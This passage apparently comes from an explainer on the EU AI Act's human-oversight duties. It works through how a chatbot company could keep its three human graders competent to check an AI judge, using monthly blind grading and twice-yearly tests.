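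Neither article sets a minimum number of unaided cases or requires a test with the AI switched off. The duty to use competent overseers presumably lasts as long as the system is in use, but an employer that never tests its overseers can't know whether they are still competent.

The chatbot company's AI judge probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the company would have to decide for itself how much practice to pay for. Once its three remaining graders had relearned the job, they could each grade the same 40 randomly chosen answers a month before seeing the AI judge's verdicts, then discuss any disagreements. This would give the company 480 freshly graded answers a year to replace its outdated ones. Each grader could also take a test of 100 past answers twice a year. At a minute an answer, the grading and tests would take the three graders a total of about 34 hours a year, plus discussion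 time. The company could increase the monthly number if their test scores fell, and try reducing it if the scores held steady for a few years.
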